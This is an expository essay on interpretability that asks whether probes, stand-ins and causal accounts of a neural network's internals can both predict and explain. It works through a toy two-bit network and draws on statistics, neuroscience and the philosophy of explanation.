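# Whether models of a neural network's internals can both predict and explain

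## What it means to predict and to explain a network's internals

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights, example by example, until the outputs are good enough. People design this procedure but do not write the rules that the finished network follows, and they cannot find those rules just by looking at the weights. Interpretability is the effort to work out what the rules are.

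Researchers try to predict and explain a network's internals by building smaller models that take in what happens inside the network and return something a person can check. One such model might indicate that a language network has registered the gender of a noun. Another might approximate the network's outputs with a one-line formula. Some of these models predict very well and some explain very well, but a model that does one does not necessarily do the other.

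Prediction and explanation both start from a network's activations. A network works in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it with its weights and passes on a new list. An activation is the list that one layer computes for one input. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total instead of replacing what came before. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes this total as a shared channel that the network's parts read from and write to. Whatever an early layer writes can therefore stay in the channel for many layers, whether or not a later layer uses it.

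### A network with two bits

A very small network is enough to show the trouble. It receives two bits, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1. It copies both into its only hidden layer, so the activation is $h = (h_1, h_2) = (a, b)$. Then it computes its output:

$$y = 1 \cdot h_1 + 0 \cdot h_2 = a.$$

Bit $b$ reaches the hidden layer but does not affect the output. The network has only four possible inputs, so a reader can check every claim about it by hand.

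A probe is a small model that predicts a chosen property from a network's activations. The researcher collects activations, labels each with the property's value, and trains the probe on the pairs while leaving the network unchanged. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a network $f$ that maps a text $x$ to a sentiment label. Its activation at layer $l$ is $f_l(x)$, and a probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to part-of-speech tags, though the network's own task does not require outputting them. A property is decodable when a probe can predict it from the activations.

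In the two-bit network, the probe $g(h) = h_2$ predicts $b$ correctly on all four inputs, so $b$ is perfectly decodable. Trained networks can also contain features like $b$. In the image-classification experiments of *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), features irrelevant to the task stayed decodable above chance after training.

An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation while the network runs, made to see its effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls this causal testing. The researcher may set part of the activation to zero, swap in values from another input, or shift it in some direction. A network causally uses information when altering that information changes the output in the way its content implies. The change has to match the content because scrambling an activation at random will usually change the output too, but the researcher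 learns much less from that.

Flipping $h_2$ in the two-bit network never changes the output, while flipping $h_1$ changes it on all four inputs. So the network causally uses $a$ but not $b$. This could not be inferred from the probe's perfect score, because a probe for $a$ would have scored the same.

The remaining tool is the stand-in, a simpler model that imitates a network or part of it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a well-known method, LIME, which takes one decision, varies the input slightly, and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses. The fitted model holds only near that decision. Fidelity is how closely a stand-in matches what the network computes on stated inputs and interventions. These must be stated because a stand-in can be faithful in one region and useless in the next. For the two-bit network, the stand-in "output $a$"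 is exact on every input.

### Directions, sparse autoencoders and steering

The two-bit network is unusually simple in that each stored number represents one thing. Suppose it instead stored the sum and the difference, $h = (a+b,\ a-b)$, and output their average. The output would still be $a$, but neither stored number would be $a$ or $b$, and a researcher who changed $h_2$ alone would change both bits at once. To change only $b$, the researcher would have to move the activation along the direction $(1, -1)$.

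Individual numbers in real activations often respond to several unrelated things in the same way, and this is the motive for the sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the standard form that Barez and colleagues give, an encoder turns the activation $h$ into a list of coefficients $z$, a dictionary $D$ turns them back into an activation, and training minimises, on average over many activations,

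$$\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the coefficients' sizes, which drives most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

In the mixed-up version of the two-bit network, every activation is $a$ times $(1,1)$ plus $b$ times $(1,-1)$. These two directions form the dictionary one would hope for, but adding $(1,0)$ would allow a sparser reconstruction. When both bits are 1, the activation is $(2,0)$, which the larger dictionary could rebuild from one direction instead of two. The extra entry would mean "both bits are on", which is true of the input but plays no separate part in the network's computation.

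Steering is the most direct use of directions. To change the network's behaviour, the researcher adds a chosen direction $v$ to the activation, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. One common way to compute $v$, which Barez and colleagues describe, is to take the average activation on inputs that bring out a behaviour and subtract the average on inputs that do not. Researchers have used steering in this way to make language models more or less likely to refuse requests. Because steering is an intervention, a shift in behaviour that matches what the researcher expected is also some evidence that the network uses the information the direction carries, though it need not reveal the whole mechanism.

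### Where linear probes came from

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes for networks that classify images. At each layer $k$ they trained a separate classifier, $\mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + c)$, which turns weighted sums of the activation $h_k$ into a probability for each class. The probes sent no signal back into the network. Alain and Bengio compared them to thermometers taking simultaneous readings at many points. Several research groups working on language were developing the idea at about the same time. Belinkov traces the first studies of this kind to Köhn and to Gupta and colleagues, who in 2015 trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

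The motive was a puzzle about information. If a network turns an input $X$ into an activation $Y$ and then into a later activation $Z$, a theorem called the data processing inequality gives

$$I(X; Z) \le I(X; Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Later layers can lose information about the image and can never gain any. Yet Alain and Bengio found that linear probes did better the deeper they went. In ResNet-50, an image network with a thousand possible classes, a probe on the raw input was wrong 99% of the time. After the first of the network's sixteen blocks the error was 94%, and after the last it was 31%, with only one small step backwards on the way.

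They answered that the layers rearrange information into a form that a linear classifier can use. They illustrated this with a photograph of a lion beside a printout of the image file's bytes. The printout holds more information, but a person could recognize the lion in time to escape only from the photograph.

A linear probe measures how accessible a property is in a network's layers, which is different from how much information about it they contain. A property can become more accessible even when the network is untrained. In a small network for handwritten digits, layers with random weights reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

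Alain and Bengio wanted the readings so they could see what each layer contributes, follow training, and catch failures that don't show up in the overall error rate. In one test, they built an excessively deep network of 128 layers, with a shortcut that let the signal skip the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the first half.

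Those probes mostly predicted the classes that the network was trained to output, and the network probably uses the information it holds about those classes. A sentiment classifier could more easily hold information about part-of-speech tags without using it. Belinkov remarks that early probing work largely took for granted that the network uses what the probe finds.

### Four things a model of the internals may predict

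Predictive accuracy is how often a model of a network's internals correctly predicts a stated target. Researchers use at least four different targets, and much confusion comes from not saying which one is meant.

A probe uses a network's activation to predict a property of the input, such as the value of $b$ or the part of speech of a word. If the probe succeeds, this shows that the activation contains information about the property.

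A stand-in usually predicts the network's output. "Output $a$" does this without error, and it does so without looking inside the network at all.

The output after an intervention is harder to predict, because the researcher has put the network into a state that the input alone would not have produced. Stand-ins that make the same predictions on ordinary runs can now disagree, depending on which quantity they refer to. Suppose the input is $a = 1$ and someone flips its stored copy, the first stored number, to 0. The network then outputs 0. A stand-in that refers to the first stored number predicts this correctly, while one that refers to the input bit wrongly predicts 1.

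A researcher may also want to predict how a network behaves on new kinds of input. Suppose the researcher has seen the two-bit network run only on inputs where $a$ and $b$ are equal. "Output $a$" and "output $b$" both fit everything observed so far, but they disagree on every remaining input, so one of them must be wrong each time. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, deliberately created this situation by training 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses, using only strings on which two rules agree: that there are equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and that they nest properly. Only strings such as ")(", which satisfies the counting rule but breaks the nesting rule, show which rule a network follows.

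In the two-bit network, an intervention can rule out "output $b$" before the network is tested on unfamiliar inputs. When $a = b = 0$, flipping the stored $b$ leaves the output at 0, whereas "output $b$" would change it to 1. Trained networks can be less straightforward. Li and colleagues found internal patterns that predict which rule a network follows but don't cause it to follow that rule.

The table below shows how many of the four inputs each model of the two-bit network gets right, for each target that these inputs can test. Guessing would get two out of four right.

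| Model of the internals | Value of $b$ | Output | Output after flipping stored $b$ | Output after flipping stored $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for $b$ | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stand-in: "output the input bit $a$" | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Causal account: "output the first stored number" | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

No model in the table is best on every measure. The probe for $b$ is best on one, but it predicts the network's behavior no better than chance.

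### Two senses of "explain"

"Explain" is also ambiguous. In one sense, to explain an output is to name the internal variables that cause it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) makes this precise by treating a causal structure as a set of counterfactual statements about interventions that the network must satisfy. For the two-bit network, the statements are that setting the first stored number to 1 would make the output 1, setting it to 0 would make the output 0, and changing the second stored number would make no difference in either case. The causal account in the table implies all of these statements, while the stand-in about the input bit implies none because it doesn't mention anything inside the network. The probe for $b$ identifies the one variable that has no effect on the output.

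In the other sense, an explanation is an account short enough for a person to use. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) adopts a version of this for single units in a network, where the goal is to approximate, in terms a person can understand, how the unit's activation depends on the input. An example is "This unit responds to pictures of dogs." Such an explanation can be accurate and helpful while leaving open what, if anything, the rest of the network does with the unit.

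An account can easily succeed in one sense and fail in the other. A complete printout of the weights and the arithmetic contains the answer to every question about causes, but nobody can use it. A one-line story is easy to use but may describe nothing that happens in the network. Barez and colleagues make a related distinction between plausible explanations, which seem reasonable to people, and faithful ones, which reflect the actual computation.

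From here on, explanatory power combines elements of both senses. It is how far a model shows which internal variables produce the behaviour, in a form that a person or a stated procedure can use. A model can satisfy both senses at once. According to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), a causal account can have a far simpler structure than the network it describes, with many individual numbers grouped into a few variables. The account "Output the first stored number" is both very short and causally correct.

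### When the two come apart

Prediction and explanation only seem to conflict in the two-bit network. The probe for $b$ predicts perfectly but explains nothing, and the mistake is to treat a test of what the network stores as a test of what it uses. One intervention corrects this mistake and gives a short, causal account that is correct about every output.

It may not always be possible to both predict and explain a large network's internals. Some computations may have no short description, in which case any account brief enough for a person to understand would get some outputs wrong, whatever method produced it. Barez and colleagues also allow that networks may contain concepts people have no words for, which would separately limit what a readable account can include.

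Some research aims for both prediction and explanation. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) train one model to compress a network's activations into a short list of concepts and another to answer questions about the network's behaviour from that list alone. The goal is a readable list that leads to correct answers. But training rewards correct answers, so a separate test is still needed to determine whether the network itself computes with the listed concepts.

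Not everyone thinks this further test is always needed. Li and colleagues call their aim instrumentalist, after the view in the philosophy of science that theories exist to predict observations and need not describe what is really there. A pattern that reliably goes with a behaviour is enough for someone who only wants to forecast it, but someone who wants to repair the network needs to know what produces the behaviour. For that person, it matters whether a good predictor fails to explain because of the method or because of the problem itself. A gap that comes from the method is a reason to change the method, but if no method could close it, the sensible course is to decide which aim to give up, and how much of it.

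## The case that prediction and explanation conflict by nature

Some researchers argue that part of the gap between prediction and explanation is permanent. Their arguments come mostly from statistics, neuroscience and the theory of computation. These arguments may hold in their own fields but not for neural networks, which researchers can observe and alter far more freely than an economy or a brain.

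### A false model can predict better than the true one

In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) observes that economists and psychologists use statistical models almost entirely to test causal theories, and often assume that a model that explains well must also predict well. She argues that this assumption can be wrong even when the causal theory is right and the researcher has written it down correctly.

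Suppose a researcher fits a model $\hat f$ to a sample, then uses it to predict the outcome $Y$ of a new case with input $x$. If $f$ is the true relationship, the expected squared error has three parts:

$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \big(E[\hat f(x)]-f(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat f(x)).$$

The first part is noise, which would remain even if the researcher knew $f$ exactly. The second is squared bias, the error from giving the model the wrong form. The third is estimation variance, which arises because the researcher has only a limited sample, and another sample would have led to a slightly different model. Someone who wants to explain tries above all to keep bias low, while someone who wants to predict cares only about the total and will accept some bias if variance falls by more than squared bias rises.

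A small example shows how this can favour a false model. Let the truth be

$$y = \beta_1 x_1 + 0.1\,x_2 + \varepsilon,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise $\varepsilon$ also has variance 1. The true model includes both predictors. The false model drops $x_2$, which amounts to claiming that $x_2$ has no effect. This adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$ to the average error as squared bias. But each coefficient that the researcher has to estimate from $n$ cases adds about $1/n$ in variance, so the false model saves $1/n$.

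| Sample size | Error of the true model, $1 + 2/n$ | Error of the false model, $1.01 + 1/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.040 | 1.030 |
| 100 | 1.020 | 1.020 |
| 200 | 1.010 | 1.015 |

With 50 cases, the estimate of the second coefficient is typically off by about 0.14, which is more than the coefficient itself, so assuming that the coefficient is zero gives better predictions than using the estimate. With 200 cases, the typical error falls to 0.07, and the true model predicts better.

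The false model's advantage here is only about one percent of the total error. It grows when a theory contains many weak causes. Dropping 20 predictors like $x_2$ at $n = 50$ would cut the error by about 0.2. Correlation between predictors also helps the false model. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, only 19% of the variation in $x_2$ would be independent of $x_1$, and the two models would tie at about 526 cases instead of 100.

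### What changes when the data come from a network

Shmueli quotes the statisticians Konishi and Kitagawa as saying that finding the true structure and predicting well may not differ much if the data are unlimited or free of noise. Neural networks come close to meeting both conditions. A researcher can record activations on as many inputs as the available computing power allows, and the same input gives the same activation every time, apart from rounding differences. If the target is something the network computes, such as the probability it assigns to a word, the noise term is zero. In the example above, two suitable cases would then be enough to find both coefficients exactly.

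Labels can reintroduce noise and scarcity. People often supply the labels for a probe, and they may disagree about, for example, whether a sentence is sarcastic, or charge for each answer. A probe might have several thousand weights, one for each number in the activation, and only a few hundred labelled examples. A cruder probe may well predict better in that case, but more labels would remove that advantage.

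Correlation is a more serious problem, because two stored quantities may nearly always vary together on ordinary inputs. Recording more of these inputs will not separate them. An intervention can, as it did in the two-bit network, but economists can rarely intervene in this way.

So Shmueli's argument gives a reason to collect more data and to intervene, but it does not establish a built-in conflict for networks. She treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate dimensions, not mutually exclusive aims, and holds that any model has some amount of each. In her view, an accurate predictor can even help the explainer by showing how predictable a phenomenon is, and so how much an existing theory leaves out. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025), a competition to predict brain responses to films, adds that researchers can try huge numbers of stimuli on an accurate model and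 then check the interesting results in real brains.

However, more data cannot remove the bias that a researcher deliberately accepts to keep an account short. The other arguments for a conflict depend on this kind of bias.

### Choosing a probe to suit the question

Shmueli advises researchers to decide on their goal before they build a model. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, give similar advice about probes, drawing on neuroscience, where such tools have a longer history. They identify two choices a researcher has to make.

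One is whether the probe is a decoder or an encoder. The probes described so far are decoders, which predict a property from the activations. An encoder predicts the activations from a set of properties. The two can give very different scores for the same layer. Suppose a layer has 1,000 numbers that vary independently and by equal amounts, and one of them stores the bit $b$. A decoder could recover $b$ perfectly, but an encoder given only $b$ could account for only a thousandth of the layer's variation.

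The other choice is expressivity, the range of relationships that the probe is able to learn. Ivanova and colleagues match both choices to five goals:

| Research goal | Direction | Expressivity |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether anything can predict the property from the activations | Decoder | Unlimited |
| Find out which of two sets of properties better matches the activations | Encoder | Can be unlimited, unless one set fully determines the other |
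| Find where to intervene | Either | No constraint from theory |
| Find out whether later layers could easily use the property | Decoder | Limited to what a later layer could plausibly compute |
| Discover how the network arranges the property | Either | As simple as possible, since the form of the probe is itself the hypothesis |

Researchers pursuing the fourth goal usually choose a linear probe. Ivanova and colleagues warn that this is only a rough proxy, because most steps between the layers of a language network are nonlinear. They also note a limit on what interventions reveal, since removing part-of-speech information from an early layer may damage the network's performance even if the network doesn't use that information until several layers later.

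This moderate position implies that researchers should not expect one probe to serve every goal, but it allows a single project to use several, such as a decoder to locate a property and an intervention to test whether the network uses it. When a very flexible decoder predicts well but reveals nothing about mechanism, the reason is how the researcher built it. This leaves open whether another model of the same network could both predict and explain.

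### The trade-off in neuroscience

The philosopher Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, describes a conflict that even unlimited data would not remove. She argues that people can understand a complicated system only through simplified models, while predicting it accurately takes models too complicated to grasp. Following the philosopher Henk de Regt, she counts a model as graspable if scientists can foresee, in qualitative terms, how it will behave without doing the exact calculation.

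Her first case is the motor cortex, a brain region involved in controlling movement. Engineers record its activity in order to let people with implanted electrodes move a cursor or a robotic arm. For nearly three decades they could use a very simple decoder, the population vector algorithm. It gives each neuron $i$ a preferred direction $p_i$, and predicts the movement by adding up these directions, weighted by the neurons' firing rates $r_i$:

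$$\hat d = \sum_i r_i\, p_i.$$

If a neuron that prefers "down" fires strongly and one that prefers "left" fires moderately, anyone can see that the population vector algorithm will predict movement down and slightly to the left. The algorithm falsely assumes that firing varies as the cosine of the angle between the intended and preferred directions, and that preferred directions are evenly spread. Later decoders added smoothing but kept the linear relationship between firing and movement. Recurrent neural networks, which contain feedback loops, outperformed these decoders. They moved the cursor to its targets faster and coped better with day-to-day changes in the neurons, but their builders could not describe how firing related to movement.

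Models of vision followed the same pattern. Early models treated a cell in the retina or the primary visual cortex as adding up the light in one part of its field of view, subtracting the light in another and converting the result to a firing rate. They predicted responses to dots and bars quite well but failed on photographs. Convolutional networks, the kind used for image recognition, did much better after training on 25 minutes of film. One trained only on flickering noise still predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well.

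Chirimuuta traces the older models' intelligibility to four features. They included a possible wiring of the neurons, their assumptions about the neural code were explicit, their outputs were roughly proportional to their inputs, and the function they computed was written out. In response to the suggestion that researchers will eventually learn to read the newer networks too, she argues that even if someone wrote out the full function, it would be nonlinear and have far more terms, so a scientist could not tell from it what changing one variable would do. She expects this problem not in all of science but where a system has many nonlinear dependencies and scientists want to predict it outside simplified laboratory conditions.

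This leaves her with a puzzle, because the models she credits with giving understanding are false. She resolves it with a non-factive account of understanding, on which a person can understand a system without believing a true, or even approximately true, explanation of it. A model as complicated as the brain would be no easier to comprehend than the brain, so a useful model has to leave some things out and distort others. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) reports that philosophers disagree about what idealisations are but agree that they should not be judged by their accuracy.

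The non-factive account makes the trade-off partly a matter of definition. If understanding means being able to foresee roughly what a model will do, then a simpler model will usually provide more understanding, however wrong it is about the system. Explanatory power, as defined earlier, also requires the right internal variables. Someone who plans to alter a network can accept a false account only if its errors don't concern the part they plan to alter.

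### Accurate models that people can partly read

Chirimuuta's history of the field is broadly right. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) lists hand-built, interpretable models of several brain areas, in macaques and rodents, that predicted neural activity poorly. But their failure does not show that all interpretable models must fail, and later work on both of her cases gives reason to doubt that they must.

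In *An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding*, Perkins, Amematsro and colleagues (2025) suggest that the older decoders performed worse because their assumptions about motor cortex were wrong. In recordings from a primate turning a hand pedal, they found moments when the hand's position and speed were nearly identical but the neural activity was very different. This is a problem for a decoder that looks for fixed directions in neural activity that represent velocity. Their own decoder, MINT, instead stores typical paths that the whole population's activity follows over time, each paired with the movement that accompanied it. Given new activity, MINT finds the path, or blend of neighbouring paths, that most probably produced it, and reads off the corresponding movement.

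MINT outperformed other interpretable methods in every comparison and flexible machine-learning methods in 37 of 42. This is strong evidence against the claim that accuracy in this area requires a hidden function. It is weaker evidence against Chirimuuta's full claim, because Perkins and colleagues call a method interpretable when it makes its assumptions explicit instead of learning them from data. A scientist can state exactly how MINT works and why it should suit the motor cortex, but couldn't foresee a movement by glancing at a few firing rates, which the population vector algorithm made possible.

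Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, instead tried to simplify an accurate network. They started with a convolutional network of the salamander retina, from the same line of work as the one Chirimuuta discusses. It predicted responses to natural scenes almost as well as the retina's randomness allows. It also reproduced an odd effect that was absent from its training data. When one flash is missing from a regular series, some retinal cells fire a large burst, and the delay before the burst depends on the rhythm of the flashes.

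The network's first layer had 8 kinds of filter at 36 × 36 positions, or 10,368 units. To find out which of these mattered, Tanaka and colleagues turned the stimulus up gradually from nothing to full strength and added up each unit's effect on the output along the way. Because the flashes filled the whole field of view, all positions of a given filter received the same input, so the sum reduced to eight terms:

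$$r = \sum_{c=1}^{8} G_c(s)\,(W_c * s).$$

Here $r$ is the cell's firing rate, $s$ is the recent stimulus, $W_c * s$ is the response of filter $c$, and $G_c(s)$ is that filter's effective weight for this stimulus. The equation is exact. They then kept only the three filters that contributed most, one responding to light going off and two to light coming on. One "on" filter peaks early and is active only when the flashes come quickly, while the other peaks later and is always active. This explains why the burst's peak shifts with the rhythm of the flashes. An earlier model with one "on" and one "off" pathway had failed to reproduce that shift.

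The result is a circuit that a person can draw and a new hypothesis for biologists to test. But full-field flashes are the sort of simplified condition that Chirimuuta sets apart. Because the effective weights depend on the stimulus, the three-filter circuit explains responses to the flashes, but predicting responses to natural film still requires the whole network.

*Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes a network that Gonçalves and Welchman trained to estimate depth from pairs of images, as people do with two eyes. They traced its weights and found that it worked mainly by suppressing false matches between the images rather than finding true ones. They turned this strategy into a short mathematical model, which reproduced several unexplained quirks of human depth perception. So a complicated network can sometimes contain a simple strategy that researchers may not know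 about until they examine the network.

### Explanations that grow with the system

Many networks may have no simple strategy to find. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) compares tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 games, yet a player who follows three rules cannot lose. Nobody has found anything similar for Go, though people have spent a very long time trying to write down how to play it well. Any short list of rules for Go leaves out many others that would still improve play.

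Lillicrap and Kording expect a network with broad, human-like abilities to be even harder to compress, because so much of what it must know is arbitrary. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them and that a famous song mentions red ones, and they couldn't derive these facts from a general principle. In physics, temperature and pressure can summarize the state of an enormous number of atoms because the atoms are interchangeable, but the units of a trained network are not. They therefore advise researchers to study the network's architecture, training objective and learning rule, which do have short descriptions.

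Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, states the argument mathematically. He measures the complexity of a function $f$ by $K(f)$, the length of the shortest program that computes it, and treats an explanation as a simpler function $g$ that approximates $f$. If $K(g) < K(f)$, then $g$ must differ from $f$ on at least one input, because if they agreed on every input they would be the same function and $K(g)$ would equal $K(f)$.

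The theorem is certain but weak, because it guarantees only one disagreement, which could fall on an input that never comes up. Rao also shows that for functions with a limit on their steepness, the length of an accurate explanation can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. This cannot be true of every such function, since one that always outputs zero can be explained in a single line. He also finds that explanations of a function's behaviour in one region can be much shorter than explanations of the whole function, which fits the three-filter circuit for the retina. Researchers have to measure how much accuracy a short explanation loses on a real network.

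Program length is also a doubtful measure of understanding. Suppose a network learns Go entirely by playing against itself, and all the random choices in its training come from a generator that starts from a known number. The training code and that number determine every weight, so a fairly short program can produce the finished network, even if it takes a long time to run. The network is therefore simple by Rao's measure, though its strategy may still be obscure. The same example counts against the advice to study the training code instead. That code may explain how the network came to exist, but it does not show which internal variables lead to a particular move.

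The complete printout of a network's arithmetic is at the other extreme. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accepts it as a valid explanation, because it is causal and an experiment could prove it wrong, but does not consider it a good one.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers the sceptics from inside the field. He describes them as believing that faithful explanations grow with the systems they describe until they are useless. He replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He argues that they should therefore be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. He grants that current approaches may not be enough, and takes this as a reason to look for better ones.

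This answers worries about noisy or scarce data well, but it answers the complexity argument less completely. Lillicrap and Kording already assume that researchers can see every weight and run any experiment, and they still doubt that a short account exists. Having built a network doesn't help much either, since nobody wrote the rules that it learned. Full access does allow a thorough search, and Lillicrap and Kording leave room for one to succeed. They imagine an intermediate language, between code and weights, in which programmers could write a capable network directly instead of training it. That is a very high standard, and an account could fall far short of it and still help an engineer choose which internal variable to change.

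## The case that one causal model can do both

People who argue for a built-in conflict mostly judge a model by how well it predicts an undisturbed system. Some philosophers of science instead judge it by how well it predicts what happens when somebody changes the system. By their standard, a model cannot explain well and predict badly, because explaining consists of getting those predictions right.

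### One logical form for explaining and predicting

In 1948, the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explanation and prediction share one logical form. In both, a person takes general laws $L$ and particular facts $C$, and deduces from them a statement $E$ about an event:

$$L_1,\dots,L_r,\; C_1,\dots,C_k \;\vdash\; E.$$

Prediction and explanation differ only in timing, a claim philosophers call the symmetry thesis. For example, an astronomer can use the laws of motion and the present positions of the Earth, Moon and Sun to predict an eclipse next year. Repeating the same calculation after the eclipse explains why it happened.

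A sailor can predict a storm from a falling barometer, but the barometer does not explain the storm, since low air pressure causes both. This is a counterexample to the thesis, which implies that every sound prediction is also an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a similar case in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), where a shark attack lets someone predict with 85% confidence that ice cream sales will be above average that day. Hot weather may well account for both.

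A defender of the thesis could answer that these are rough correlations, not laws. The flagpole example, which goes back to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, rules out this answer. When the sun stands at an angle $\theta$ above the horizon, a pole of height $h$ casts a shadow of length

$$s = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}.$$

When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. The law that gives the shadow's length also lets someone who has measured only the shadow and the angle deduce the pole's height exactly, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall.

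Hempel later defended only half of the thesis, the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. The philosopher Michael Scriven gave a counterexample to this half too. Paresis, a form of brain damage, occurs only in people with untreated syphilis, though most people with untreated syphilis never develop it. The syphilis explains a patient's paresis, but a doctor who knew about the syphilis beforehand should have predicted that the patient would not develop paresis.

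### What would have happened otherwise

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward argues that to explain an outcome is to say how it would have differed if something had changed one factor without disturbing the outcome's other causes. Philosophers call this view interventionism. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, say that $X$ directly causes $Y$ if some possible intervention on $X$ would change $Y$, or the probability of $Y$, while every other variable stays fixed.

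This deals with all three examples. Sawing the pole in half would halve the shadow, but building a wall that cuts the shadow short would not change the pole's height. So the height explains the shadow but not the reverse, even though the equation lets us calculate either from the other. Curing the patient's syphilis in time would have prevented the paresis, so the syphilis explains the paresis, even though the paresis was unlikely.

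For the barometer, suppose that pressure is low on one day in five, that storms follow on 80% of those days and 5% of the others, and that the barometer tracks the pressure perfectly. A sailor who sees a low reading should expect a storm with probability 0.8. Now suppose someone picks a day at random and pushes the needle down by hand. The probability of a storm is then

$$0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.2,$$

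the same as on any other day. A model that treats the barometer as the cause would still predict 0.8.

On this view, the causal part of explanatory power is a kind of predictive accuracy. Let $M_i(x)$ be a network's output on input $x$ after intervention $i$, and let $E_i(x)$ be the output that some account of the network predicts. The account's accuracy is then

$$A(E) = \Pr_{x,\,i}\big[E_i(x) = M_i(x)\big],$$

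where the probability runs over a stated set of inputs and interventions. If the only "intervention" in the set is to leave the network alone, $A$ is just ordinary accuracy at predicting outputs.

The earlier table for the two-bit network covers 12 predictions of its output. The account "output the first stored number" gets all 12 right, and the stand-in "output the input bit $a$" gets 8. Without the four cases in which the researcher flips the first stored number, both would score perfectly. Such a score therefore means little unless the researcher also reports which interventions were tested.

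Medicine also needs predictions about the effects of changes. In *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) warn against interpreting ordinary prediction models causally, but note that people who use these models to make decisions often need to know what an intervention would do. A model may correctly predict that patients on a certain drug tend to die sooner, because doctors give the drug to the sickest patients. That prediction is useful to an insurer but could mislead a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug.

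### Experiments that economists cannot run

This account of explanation is hard to apply in the social sciences. Shmueli observes that researchers there almost always test causal theories by fitting models of association to observational data, and take the causes from the theory. Northcott (2017), in *When are purely predictive models best?*, argues that a model has to succeed empirically before it can explain, and that in many social and field sciences only purely predictive models succeed. He and Woodward agree that a causal story that fails to predict does not explain. But if Northcott is right, some fields may have no causal model that predicts well enough to explain.

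Researchers who study neural networks can run experiments that economists cannot. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare these researchers to a physicist who could move each atom at will. With a few lines of code, they can change one variable in a network while holding every other variable fixed, which is only an idealisation in an economy.

The right variables are still not obvious, because they are often directions rather than single stored numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare these variables to subatomic particles, which physicists had to propose before they could test for them.

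### Integrative modelling

Social scientists have a name for work that both explains and predicts. Hofman, Watts and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*, sort research by whether it aims mainly to explain or to predict, and by whether it concerns a system as it stands or a system that someone has changed. They wrote about people, but the scheme carries over to networks easily:

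| | The network as it stands | The network after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly explaining | Describe: which inputs activate a unit? | Estimate an effect: how far does the output move when the unit is set to zero? |
| Mainly predicting | Forecast: what will the network output on similar inputs? | Integrative modelling: what will it output after a change nobody has tried, given what causes what? |

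Integrative modelling is rare in the field, according to the Computational Social Science Lab, which Watts directs. Hofman and colleagues suggest that researchers alternate between explanatory and predictive work, test models in new domains, and register their analyses in advance.

Interpretability researchers could register their predictions in advance with very little effort. Someone who zeroes a unit and sees the output change has estimated an effect, and may then make up a story about the unit to explain it. To show that the story is a good causal model, they would have to write down what it predicts for other changes to the network and then make those changes.

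### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the search for the mechanisms by which a network produces its behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that an explanation counts as part of this field only if it meets four conditions.

The explanation must be model-level, meaning it concerns the network itself, not the product around it. A chatbot may add random sampling, search tools or repeated calls to the network, so a perfect account of the network could still fail to predict what the chatbot does. The explanation must also be ontic, meaning it is about things that really exist. "The pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle into it" describes a chain of causes, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether. Finally, the explanation must be falsifiable, meaning an experiment could show it to be wrong.

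The remaining condition, that the explanation be causal-mechanistic, is the most demanding, because it requires every step from cause to effect. "The rod expanded because all metals expand when heated" would have satisfied Hempel and Oppenheim, but it fails this condition. The mechanistic explanation is that heat makes the atoms vibrate harder, which pushes them further apart and lengthens the rod. Woodward's standard is looser. On his view, the height of the pole explains the length of its shadow even without an account of how light travels.

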